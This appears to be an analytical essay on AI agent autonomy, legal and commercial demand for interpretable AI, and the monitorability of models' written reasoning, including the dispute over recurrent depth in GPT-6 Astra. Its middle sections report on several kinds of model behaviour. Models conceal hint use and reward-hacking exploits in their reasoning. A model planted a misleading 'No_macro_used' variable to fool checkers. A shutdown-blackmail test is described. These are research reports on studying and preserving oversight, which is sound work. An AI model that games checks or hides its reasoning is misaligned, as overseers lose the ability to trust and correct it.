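| Fixed workflow | Repeated procedures with known steps | Insurers, banks and others that must control each step | Handles unforeseen cases badly |
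| One general agent with tools | Varied tasks with results that are easy to check | Programmers and technology companies | Needs broad permissions |
| Team of agents | Large jobs that divide into independent parts | Large companies with money for extra computing | Coordination costs and errors |
| Small specialised model | Narrow tasks in great numbers, or with strict limits on delay | Companies with their own data and engineers | Needs retraining as tasks or models change |

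Ease of use therefore explains why organisations build on general language models, but it is a much weaker explanation of why they would let those models act alone. Outside programming, organisations have mostly used plain-language instructions to set up short, supervised procedures. These are closer to Drexler's limited services than to the characters in Smallville, which planned whole days for themselves. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right that organisations would choose to build on language models, but they gave no reason to expect organisations to grant those models much autonomy.

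### Whether people are allowing more autonomy

The best evidence on how long agents work alone comes from Claude Code. Anthropic timed each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew longer. One turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. This threshold then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

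The growth did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that users were giving the agent longer jobs as well as benefiting from better models. Time is a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model can do the same unsupervised work in a shorter turn, so the real increase in autonomy may have been larger.

Experienced users also approve fewer actions in advance. Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Some of this difference may arise because users who never trusted the agent gave up before their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still supervising, in a different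 way. For irreversible actions, interruption is a weaker control than advance approval because it may come after the action.

Anthropic's own staff showed similar changes. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent also contributes to its own supervision by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches.

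In the sample of tool calls from Anthropic's customers, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share with a person involved fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, so supervision was least common on the tasks that are hardest to supervise. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic cannot see whether a customer reviews the work afterwards. The company also has an interest in showing that its agents are useful and well supervised.

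Other products allow more autonomy by design. Staufer and colleagues rate agents on a scale from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Assistants that work mainly through chat are usually at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents at 4 or 5. Business platforms change level between set-up and use. A person defines the triggers, permitted actions and safeguards, and then an incoming email or a changed record can start the agent with nobody watching. HubSpot's Breeze asks for approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can act without approval. The person then controls the agent mostly through the rules written beforehand. That may be enough for an agent like Breeze, which acts mainly on the customer's own databases, but the browser agent Comet has the same level of autonomy while browsing pages written by strangers.

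Agents are therefore getting more autonomy, but mainly in programming and from experienced users. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 and reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. This shows that more people are using agents, but doesn't show that each agent has more autonomy. The rise in McKinsey's figure for large companies has the same limitation.

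Outside programming, the trend depends on why companies limit their agents. Builders told Pan and colleagues that they restrict the number of steps because problems are complex, plans are unpredictable and long runs are slow. Better models should ease all three difficulties, and companies would then loosen the limits. Pan and colleagues think that human review may still last as a deliberate part of the design. That seems most likely in work such as insurance approvals, where better models would make fewer errors but the remaining ones would be no quicker to find.

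## Who demands interpretable AI and what they get

An insurer's staff would find an agent's mistakes faster if they could see how it reached each result. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected governments, companies and consumers to want this enough to favour systems they could understand, apart from any difference in performance. Much of that demand exists, but most of it can be met with things that are easier to provide than an understanding of the system.

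### Three products under one name

Vendors and lawmakers use "interpretable" to describe a readable record of what an AI agent planned and did, an explanation of its decision, or an account of its computation. Suppose an agent refuses an insurance claim. The record lists the agent's plans and actions, such as looking up the policy, opening the medical report and sending a refusal. The explanation gives the claimant a reason, such as an exclusion for conditions that began before the policy. The account of the computation describes what happened inside the network, and might reveal that the claimant's postcode contributed to the refusal.

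A customer can get a log of an AI agent's actions, a stated reason for its decision, or an account of the computation behind it without getting the other two. The harness can log every file the agent opened, but the log doesn't show which files affected the decision. The model may have produced the reason in a claimant's letter afterwards because it sounded right. An account of the computation could expose a false reason, though few claimants could follow it.

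A harness produces a record as a by-product of running the agent, and a model can easily write an explanation, but nobody can yet fully account for the computation in a large language model. The 2023 argument depends on plans being both readable and true, and neither a record nor an explanation can establish by itself that they are true.

### Legal duties to explain

The European Union's AI Act creates the broadest legal demand for interpretable AI. Article 13 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*, providers must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The accompanying instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks, explain how to read its logs and, "where applicable", help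 users explain its output.

This has the form of the pressure that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini described, because a provider can't make up for a lack of transparency with better performance. But the article requires only an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, and good documentation will probably satisfy much of that requirement. The article doesn't require a provider to explain the network's computation or to prefer a simpler network.

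An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 also delayed the duty (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that fall under existing product-safety laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* links the delay to late technical standards and missing guidance. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

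Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on an Annex III system can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that made the decision, covering the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The right doesn't extend to critical infrastructure, or to cases where other EU law already provides it.

The amending regulation did not postpone this article, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But its force before December 2027 is uncertain because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until then. An employer could probably comply by telling a rejected applicant that software had ranked the applications and that a manager had based the decision on the ranking and a missing qualification. The employer would not have to know how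 the network produced the ranking.

American credit law is stricter about accuracy. A lender that refuses an application must give specific principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) emphasised that these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a plausible but false reason breaks the law. A lender that lets a language model judge applications and write the reasons for its decisions would struggle to show that those reasons were the real ones. It can avoid this problem by keeping an ordinary scoring model for the decision and using the language model for the paperwork.

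The Bureau has since retreated from its guidance. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders had to give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. The Bureau withdrew that circular in May 2025, and the page for the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) is now labeled "archived". The statute and regulation still require specific reasons, but lenders have less cause to expect the Bureau to enforce that requirement.

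### Audit, debugging and model risk

Companies have their own reasons to want readable systems. An auditor needs to know who approved a payment, and an engineer needs to find out why an agent deleted the wrong folder. A log of actions can answer most of these questions, and a harness can keep one whichever model it runs. Audit and debugging therefore favour agents with good logs but have little effect on the choice of network.

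Banks might be expected to demand more, because from 2011 American regulators told them in guidance to check the reasoning behind each statistical model, have independent staff challenge it, and compare its predictions with what happened. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that three regulators had replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new version will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

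The new guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI but still covers other AI models, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak. KPMG adds that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, and that regulators plan to request information about generative and agentic AI.

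A bank that replaces a statistical model with a language agent moves outside the scope of the guidance. It must still manage its risks soundly, and a cautious bank may hold agents to the old standard. But regulators have so far written detailed expectations for statistical models and none for language agents, which are harder to understand. That could change after the request for information.

### Would buyers accept a weaker system?

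The decisive test of demand for interpretability is whether buyers choose a weaker system because it is easier to interpret. If the more interpretable system is also the stronger one, its success doesn't show how much buyers value interpretability.

If a lender makes 10,000 decisions a year and loses $5,000 on each mistake, a model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 100 more mistakes and loses another $500,000 a year. The lender should choose that model only if its readability saves at least as much, for example by reducing legal costs or helping staff catch mistakes. Higher stakes increase both the value of an explanation and the loss from each point of accuracy given up.

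Public attitudes follow a similar pattern. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants valued interpretability in both more and less accurate systems, and considered it most important when stakes were high or resources scarce. But when they had to trade it against accuracy, they prioritized accuracy in those same conditions.

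Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) convened two citizens' juries in Britain, with 36 members in total. After deliberating, the jurors favoured accuracy over explanations in medical cases such as diagnosing a stroke, but thought explanations at least as important as accuracy in hiring and criminal justice. This may be because a rejected applicant can use an explanation to appeal or to do better next time, while a stroke patient mainly needs the diagnosis to be right.

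People seem willing to pay only a little for explanations. König and colleagues (2022) asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose repeatedly between imaginary personal AI assistants with different features and costs. The respondents valued explanations, but minor costs offset the benefit.

Ben David and colleagues (2021) ran a game with real financial consequences in which players could take advice from an algorithm. Players who received explanations were willing to pay more for the advice than those who didn't, and were less inclined to abandon the algorithm after it failed. The type of explanation mattered less when the algorithm performed perfectly. This suggests that explanations help most to preserve trust in an imperfect system, which is a commercial benefit even if the buyer never uses the explanations to correct anything.

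Some of that trust is misplaced. In a small experiment by Eiband and colleagues (2019), explanations that contained no real information produced about as much trust as genuine ones. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A seller can therefore profit from an explanation that reads well, and has less to gain from making it accurate.

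Companies' purchases are better evidence than experiments with imaginary products. The builders Pan and colleagues studied had given up some capability for short, fixed workflows. They come close to passing the decisive test, although they wanted control at least as much as understanding. But most chose a closed model, even though open models, whose weights anyone can download, would have let them read all the written reasoning. Convenience and support also influenced that choice, but the teams were evidently more willing to restrict what an agent did than to use a weaker model whose reasoning they could read.

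### Why developers hide the reasoning

Developers of strong models help their rivals when they publish chains of thought, because a rival can train its own model to imitate them. This technique, called distillation, can take surprisingly little data. In January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The resulting model outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

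When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. OpenAI cited competitive advantage and user experience, but also safety. It wanted to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable, and it did not want to show customers that unfiltered text. If the safety argument is right, hiding the reasoning from customers makes it more useful for the developer's own monitoring. Customers still have to trust the developer to report what it finds.

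DeepSeek took the opposite approach in January 2025 with R1, which displayed its whole chain of thought and had a licence that allowed other developers to train on the output. Within weeks, OpenAI was showing more detailed summaries of o3-mini's reasoning, though not the raw text. For a short time, competition seemed to be making reasoning more visible, which fits Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's forecast.

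The trend toward showing reasoning soon reversed. In May 2025, Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries, despite complaints from programmers who had used it to debug their products. Anthropic had shown the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, but in May it began to summarise longer passages for its Claude 4 models.

In 2026, whether a developer shows its model's reasoning largely depends on how it makes money. A company that gives away its weights gains little by hiding the reasoning, since anyone can run the model and read it. Companies that sell access to closed models usually provide summaries, and OpenAI's Codex sends the reasoning in encrypted form. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In some of these exchanges, users asked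 Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer. A later issue of the newsletter thezvi described GPT-6 Astra as the new favourite target of fraudulent distillation.

As long as written reasoning helps rivals catch up, customers probably won't be able to read the full reasoning of the strongest models. A summary is less useful for auditing, because the reader can't tell what it leaves out. Developers could limit the commercial loss by showing complete records only to selected auditors under contract, but ordinary customers would then depend on those auditors.

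### Whether the written reasoning explains the behaviour

Even a complete chain of thought may omit what caused the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the file's metadata, or a note offering an answer from unauthorised access. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged this.

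Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so brevity does not explain the omission. In the same study, models trained on tasks with exploitable scoring learned to use the exploit in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. This is worrying for anyone who relies on written reasoning to catch an agent that weakens tests.

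Newer experiments give higher figures. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) studied 12 open-weight models and found 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hint's wrong answer over the correct one. Only 11.8% of these cases contained no acknowledgement of the hint. In more than half, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, so a reader who saw only the answer would have missed it.

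| Case | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hint appealed to a professor's authority | Acknowledged in both reasoning and answer | 58.8% |
| Hint relied on consistency | Acknowledged only in the reasoning | 72.2% |
| Hint offered unethical information | Acknowledged only in the reasoning | 62.7% |

The reasoning and the answer diverged in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash but only 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. A buyer who cares about this could in principle use such a test to choose between models, but only if the reasoning is available. Hiding the reasoning protects the developer but also deprives customers of this evidence.

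The higher figures do not prove that reasoning has become more honest, because the models and the grading changed too. *Lie to Me* (2026) graded its results in two ways. A Claude Sonnet judge counted 69.7% of them as faithful, while a process that combined text matching with another model counted 82.6%. Most of the disagreement was over hints that appealed to authority or consistency, for which the judge's figures were 43 and 33 percentage points lower. A faithfulness score therefore depends heavily on what the grader accepts as an acknowledgement of the hint.

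Some researchers dispute the test itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a hint can affect a model's answer through its written reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. In one example, the hint led a model to reinterpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. In others, the model introduced a false step or skipped options it would otherwise have considered. In these cases, the written steps explained the answer in the sense that they led to it.

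*Thought Branches* (2025) investigated this by repeatedly restarting the model from different points in its reasoning to see how the likely answer changed. The influence of an unmentioned hint tended to build up gradually, and no single sentence decided the answer. An observer could follow every step and still not know why the reasoning favored one answer. To find out, they would have to run the question again without the hint, which they would only think to do if they already suspected its influence.

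The reasoning text does affect what models do. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which covert actions became more common when researchers removed signs of test awareness from a model's reasoning, and less common when they added them. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted instructions in models' reasoning. One told the model to leave Einstein out of its answer because he was human and the model hated humans. A milder version cited pseudo-scientific groups' misuse of his name instead. The planted text changed the answers, but the models did not report its influence. Asking a model why it did something is therefore a poor substitute for reading its reasoning.

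A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to complete the task. In August 2025, METR used hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing, and the reasoning almost always revealed that they had used the hints. A small bias in a single decision may not appear in the reasoning, but a complicated plan is harder to carry out without writing some of it down. Researchers have urged developers to keep reasoning informative in this way, though it has already become less so in GPT-6 Astra.

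### Translating the network's internal numbers

Another approach is to look inside the network. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, into English. One modified copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to the original, which encourages explanations that preserve information about the activation.

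Anthropic applied the method to a test in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude refused and did not mention that the situation might be a test, but the translated activations included the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In a test of destructive actions during programming, the translations showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although the written reasoning never did. The translations also showed these signs on 26% of problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

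The contrast suggests that the method does not find suspicion everywhere. But tests also look more artificial than ordinary conversations, so the translation may partly reflect this artificiality rather than a belief that affects behaviour.

A more direct case of hidden reasoning came from Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, the model was told not to use macros or Python scripts, but used Python anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The model didn't mention an evaluator in its written reasoning, but the translated activations referred to a marker for "potential checkers". The translation is more credible here than it would be alone because the misleading variable was visible in the code.

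The method is still far from giving a reliable account of the model's computation. The Decoder reports that the translations were right about general topics around 64% of the time, but about specific details only 24%. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee a true description. In an auditing exercise, investigators looked for a hidden motivation that Anthropic had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They found it in 12% to 15% of attempts with the translations, compared with less than 3% without them.

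The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, translating one activation for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 3 million tokens. It also requires access to the activations, which customers of closed models don't have. Anthropic has released versions for several open models and uses the method on its own models before release. Developers therefore benefit most. They can use it to fix products as well as to check safety. For example, it helped Anthropic trace an early model's unprompted replies in other languages to faulty training data.

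### Models designed to be interpretable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks explaining opaque models is the wrong goal for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell which group their case is in.

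Rudin also rejects the common assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. Her evidence comes mainly from structured data, such as a table of age, income and past offences. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, can draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin and her colleagues produced three short rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, that were about as accurate and that a judge could check by hand.

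She offers a theoretical reason to expect more such cases. Let L(f) be the error of a model f, and L* the lowest error of any available model. The nearly-as-good models are those with L(f) ≤ L* + ε, where ε is a small allowance. When data are noisy, this set may be large and varied, in which case it probably includes a simple model. Such a model is not guaranteed to exist, and finding one can take a lot of computing and expert effort. Companies may also prefer an opaque model because it is easier to sell as proprietary.

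If Rudin is right that interpretable models can match black boxes on structured data, lenders and courts never face the decisive test of whether they would sacrifice accuracy for interpretability. A lender that uses a scoring model for decisions and a language model for paperwork would then lose little by making the scoring model transparent.

Language models are harder to make interpretable because their input is not a short list of meaningful factors. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers reported training small transformers in which most of the weights were zero, which let them isolate the few connections responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark. But the models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability. No commercial customer would pay that much more for general use, though a small transparent model might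 still help researchers understand a larger one.

Guide Labs, a start-up, released a more practical design in February 2026. Its 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, passes much of its processing through concepts that people can identify, and lets users trace output back to those concepts and to the training data. The company claims the model has about 90% of the capability of existing models, presumably those of similar size. A bank or hospital might accept that loss for a narrow task where strict rules require explanations, but it would be harder to accept in a programming agent, where a slightly higher chance of error at each step can ruin a long job.

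## Models that reason without writing it down

Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B so that people could read more of what goes on inside a language model. Other developers are doing the opposite by building networks that do more of their reasoning before they write anything down. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or informally "neuralese". Here two of the pressures in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's forecast conflict, because the design that reasons better may be harder for people to read.

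### Why written reasoning is a bottleneck

Suppose a transformer has 100 layers and each step of a certain problem takes ten of them. The model can do only ten steps in one forward pass before it has to write something, so a 25-step problem needs notes after steps 10 and 20. An overseer who reads those notes gets two chances to see where the reasoning is going. With 200 layers of processing, the model could solve the same problem with one note. Real notes run to many tokens and don't divide a problem so neatly.

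Writing out reasoning also discards most of what the network has computed. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) calls this "wasteful". The paper's model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so one token carries at most 16 bits (log₂ 65,536). The network computes that token from a list of 5,280 numbers of 16 bits each, or 84,480 bits in all. Much of the list is probably redundant, but a token can hold only a tiny part of it.

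When a model processes later tokens, it can still use some of the computation it didn't write down. Through attention, each layer reads numbers that the layer below computed for earlier tokens. But this only moves information up the stack. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a written token, which another 100 layers could then work on.

Latent reasoning feeds a model's intermediate results back into it without writing them out as text. Geiping and colleagues expect this to need less memory than long written reasoning, and no specially prepared examples of worked solutions. They also hope it will capture kinds of thinking that people find hard to put into words, such as spatial or physical intuition. Developers could want these benefits without wanting the reasoning to be hidden, which is a side effect.

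### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth adds steps by sending each token's numbers through some of the layers several times. *Loop-μP* (2026) traces the idea to the Universal Transformer and ALBERT, two older networks that reused their layers to gain depth without adding parameters. Geiping and colleagues showed in February 2025 that recurrent depth could work in a language model with 3.5 billion parameters.

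Their network has an entry block P, a core block R and an exit block C. Given a text x and a chosen number of rounds r, it produces the next token as follows:

1. The entry block turns the text into lists of numbers: e = P(x).
2. The software fills a second set of lists, called the state, with random numbers: s₀ ~ N(0, σ²).
3. The core block combines the state with e to make a new state, and repeats this r times: sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1 to r.
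4. The exit block turns the final state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary: p = C(sᵣ).

A familiar way of calculating square roots works on the same principle. To find the square root of x, one starts with any positive guess s and repeatedly replaces it with the average of s and x/s. For x = 2 and a first guess of 1, the results are 1.5, 1.417 and 1.4142. Each round applies the same rule and brings the result closer to the answer. The calculation needs x in every round, and for the same reason the core block receives e each time, not only at the start. The first guess has little effect on the final result, and Geiping and colleagues start from random numbers partly to encourage the same property in their network.

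The entry and exit blocks have two layers each, and the core has four. During training, the number of rounds varied randomly around an average of 32 so the network would learn to work with few or many. To save memory, the researchers backpropagated through only the last eight rounds.

The trained model did better on reasoning tests when it ran more rounds. Its scores on OpenBookQA, which has fairly easy science questions, levelled off after fewer rounds than its scores on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. Running the core's 1.5 billion parameters 32 times takes as much computing as running 48 billion parameters once, so with 32 rounds the whole model needs about as much computing per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters, though it does not necessarily perform as well. Geiping and colleagues could do only one large training run, and they chose its data to bring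 out reasoning rather than to get the highest benchmark scores.

When a prompt required numerical reasoning, the model's state sometimes moved in a kind of orbit from round to round. An observer can plot this path but can't tell from it what the model is working out.

### Counting the steps nobody can read

Opaque serial depth is the number of consecutive steps a model can take before it has to write something readable. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a small example. A network has four layers, and the middle two run three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which makes eight steps. In general, the depth is

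entry layers + r × core layers + exit layers,

or 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 = 8 in this case. Geiping's model has only eight layers too, but 32 rounds give it a depth of 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132.

Written reasoning adds serial depth without adding opaque serial depth. If an ordinary eight-layer model writes 1,000 tokens, it can take up to 8,000 steps in sequence, with no more than eight between one token and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) recommends this combination of high serial depth and low opaque serial depth because it allows difficult reasoning that people can follow. The paper includes a program that calculates an upper limit on a network's opaque serial depth.

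The limit on how much a model can reason without writing it down depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a relative of Google's Gemma 4 models, drafts a whole stretch of text and revises it over many passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) measures the limit in elementary operations instead of layers and puts it at 21,235 for a comparable Gemma 4 model. DiffusionGemma's limit is 608,016 (28.6 times as high) if people can't interpret the intermediate drafts, but 23,571 (1.1 times as high) if they can. A developer could therefore get a reassuringly low figure by judging the drafts' readability leniently.

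In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, try to close this gap with a fixed standard for what counts as a readable bottleneck. Anyone who knows a model's architecture, training recipe and deployment settings can apply their measure before training begins, and ordinary fine-tuning afterwards does not change the result. Among models with public weights, they found that opaque serial depth mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They want developers to report this depth for their models.

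This measure would be hard to game, but it gives only an upper limit on how much silent reasoning a model can do. Two models of equal depth may do very different amounts because one has learned to use its layers better. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose the measure as a complement to direct tests of monitorability.

### Feeding internal states back in place of text

Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in December 2024. Instead of turning the top layer's output into a token, Coconut feeds that output, a list of numbers, straight back in at the bottom. The model can do this many times before it returns to text. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) classes the method with token generation because each latent step takes up a place in the context, as a written token would, while looping layers takes up no extra places.

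The two methods differ greatly in how much reasoning they can hide. For a network with 100 layers, the counts are as follows:

| Method | What returns to the first layer | Steps between readable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | A token after every pass | 100 |
| Recurrent depth, with every layer run twice | The state, once per token | 200 |
| Internal states fed back 50 times | The top layer's numbers after each pass | 5,100 |

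In the last row, the model makes 50 passes that produce no text and one that does. The method would also allow 500 passes without text. A looped network has to write a token after r rounds, which limits its hidden reasoning, but Geiping's design lets the operator raise r after training. Looping is therefore a modest step only if the developer keeps r small.

### How well looped models perform

Looping part of a network makes it predict better than an unlooped network of the same size. This comparison favors the looped network because it does more computing for each token. A fairer test gives both networks the same amount of computing.

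*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) ran such a test at four sizes. Each looped model ran its layers twice and had fewer parameters than the ordinary model it was compared with, so that both used the same amount of compute. For example, a looped model with 0.70 billion parameters was compared with an ordinary one with 1 billion. The looped models scored higher on average across eight benchmarks, and the advantage persisted at larger sizes.

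*Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result. Its looped model came close to an ordinary model of 3.9 billion parameters on reasoning and reading comprehension, with 37% of the parameters. It needed the same amount of computing to run and produced text just as fast, but it cost 1.4 times as much to train. A company serving millions of people might accept the higher training cost, since it trains a model once and runs it constantly.

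In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), looped models did worse than ordinary ones when training data were scarce. An ordinary model with 48 layers scored 66.02 and a looped one 63.65 at the same learning rate, and the ordinary model also led when each used the learning rate from its main run. These figures come from a single random seed, so the exact gap means little. But the direction makes sense, because running a layer a second time applies knowledge the network already has, whereas a new layer adds weights that can store more.

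Loops also take extra time and memory when the model runs. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), every extra loop delays the next token, and standard software stores a separate record of the context for each layer in each loop. Ten loops would need ten times as much memory for these records as one loop. The paper's subtitle recommends looping only once.

Most of these experiments are small by commercial standards. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), for instance, trained models of between 100 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The experiments make it plausible that a large developer would find a little looping worthwhile, but they do not show how much a frontier model would gain.

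### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. The report relied on an anonymous person who knew about the model's development, according to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, was similarly alarmed.

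OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He answered that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" and that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He expected such monitoring to get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

Astral Codex Ten explains why the figure might be reassuring. Running 100 layers twice allows as many steps as a network with 200 layers, and developers have been adding layers for years. GPT-2 had 48 and GPT-3 had 96. OpenAI never published the number for GPT-4, but if it was 120, as the blog supposes, Astra's depth is at most 240. Nobody protested when GPT-3 had twice as many layers as GPT-2. Another company could now build a network of 240 separate layers, and outsiders might never find out.

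Pachocki's figure is a good answer to the claim that Astra reasons mainly in neuralese. With at most twice GPT-4's depth, Astra still has to write down much of its work on hard problems. But outsiders have only Pachocki's word for the figure, and it describes OpenAI's models at one point in time. Looping also makes it easier to build deeper models in future, because a developer can double the number of loops without having to store and train twice as many weights, as doubling the number of ordinary layers would require. Keeping the depth low therefore becomes more a matter of choice.

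Most of the objections concerned this next step. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. If OpenAI profits from a little recurrence, rivals may copy it and then go further. Pachocki's answer did not satisfy some critics, including Kokotajlo. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the decision "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out what happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

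Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". The closest thing to a written version of that line is the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025). It describes readable reasoning as an opportunity that may be fragile, and recommends that developers of frontier models consider how their decisions affect it. The paper's 41 authors include Pachocki, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, along with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

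The paper recommends that developers consider the effects of their choices, which OpenAI can say it did. It sets no limit on depth and forbids no architecture, so whether OpenAI went too far depends on where one sets the limit. Some critics think any sacrifice of monitorability for performance breaks the norm, because a rule against all recurrence is easier to defend than a rule against too much of it. Pachocki's defence makes sense only if the amount matters.

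### What made Astra harder to monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after the report, acknowledges "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It is less clear how much the architecture contributed.

Part of the problem is that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes were not the particular cause. Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly sure it did not directly grade the reasoning. OpenAI's statement about architecture doesn't cover the other part of the problem, which is how much Astra can do without written reasoning. OpenAI says the range of tasks Astra can do this way has "greatly expanded", and cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the time horizon without written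 reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

The newsletter Understanding AI cites an outside test that supports this, in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable succeeded on 20% of a set of tasks, for example, its odds would be 1 to 4, or 0.25. Astra's odds would then be 2.15, which is a success rate of 68%.

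*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published a few days after the dispute, explains why OpenAI had relied on written reasoning. Training rewards the results of a chain of thought, and OpenAI tries not to supervise the chain itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. Pachocki adds that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from customers mainly to protect this arrangement, and only secondarily to stop rivals from copying it.

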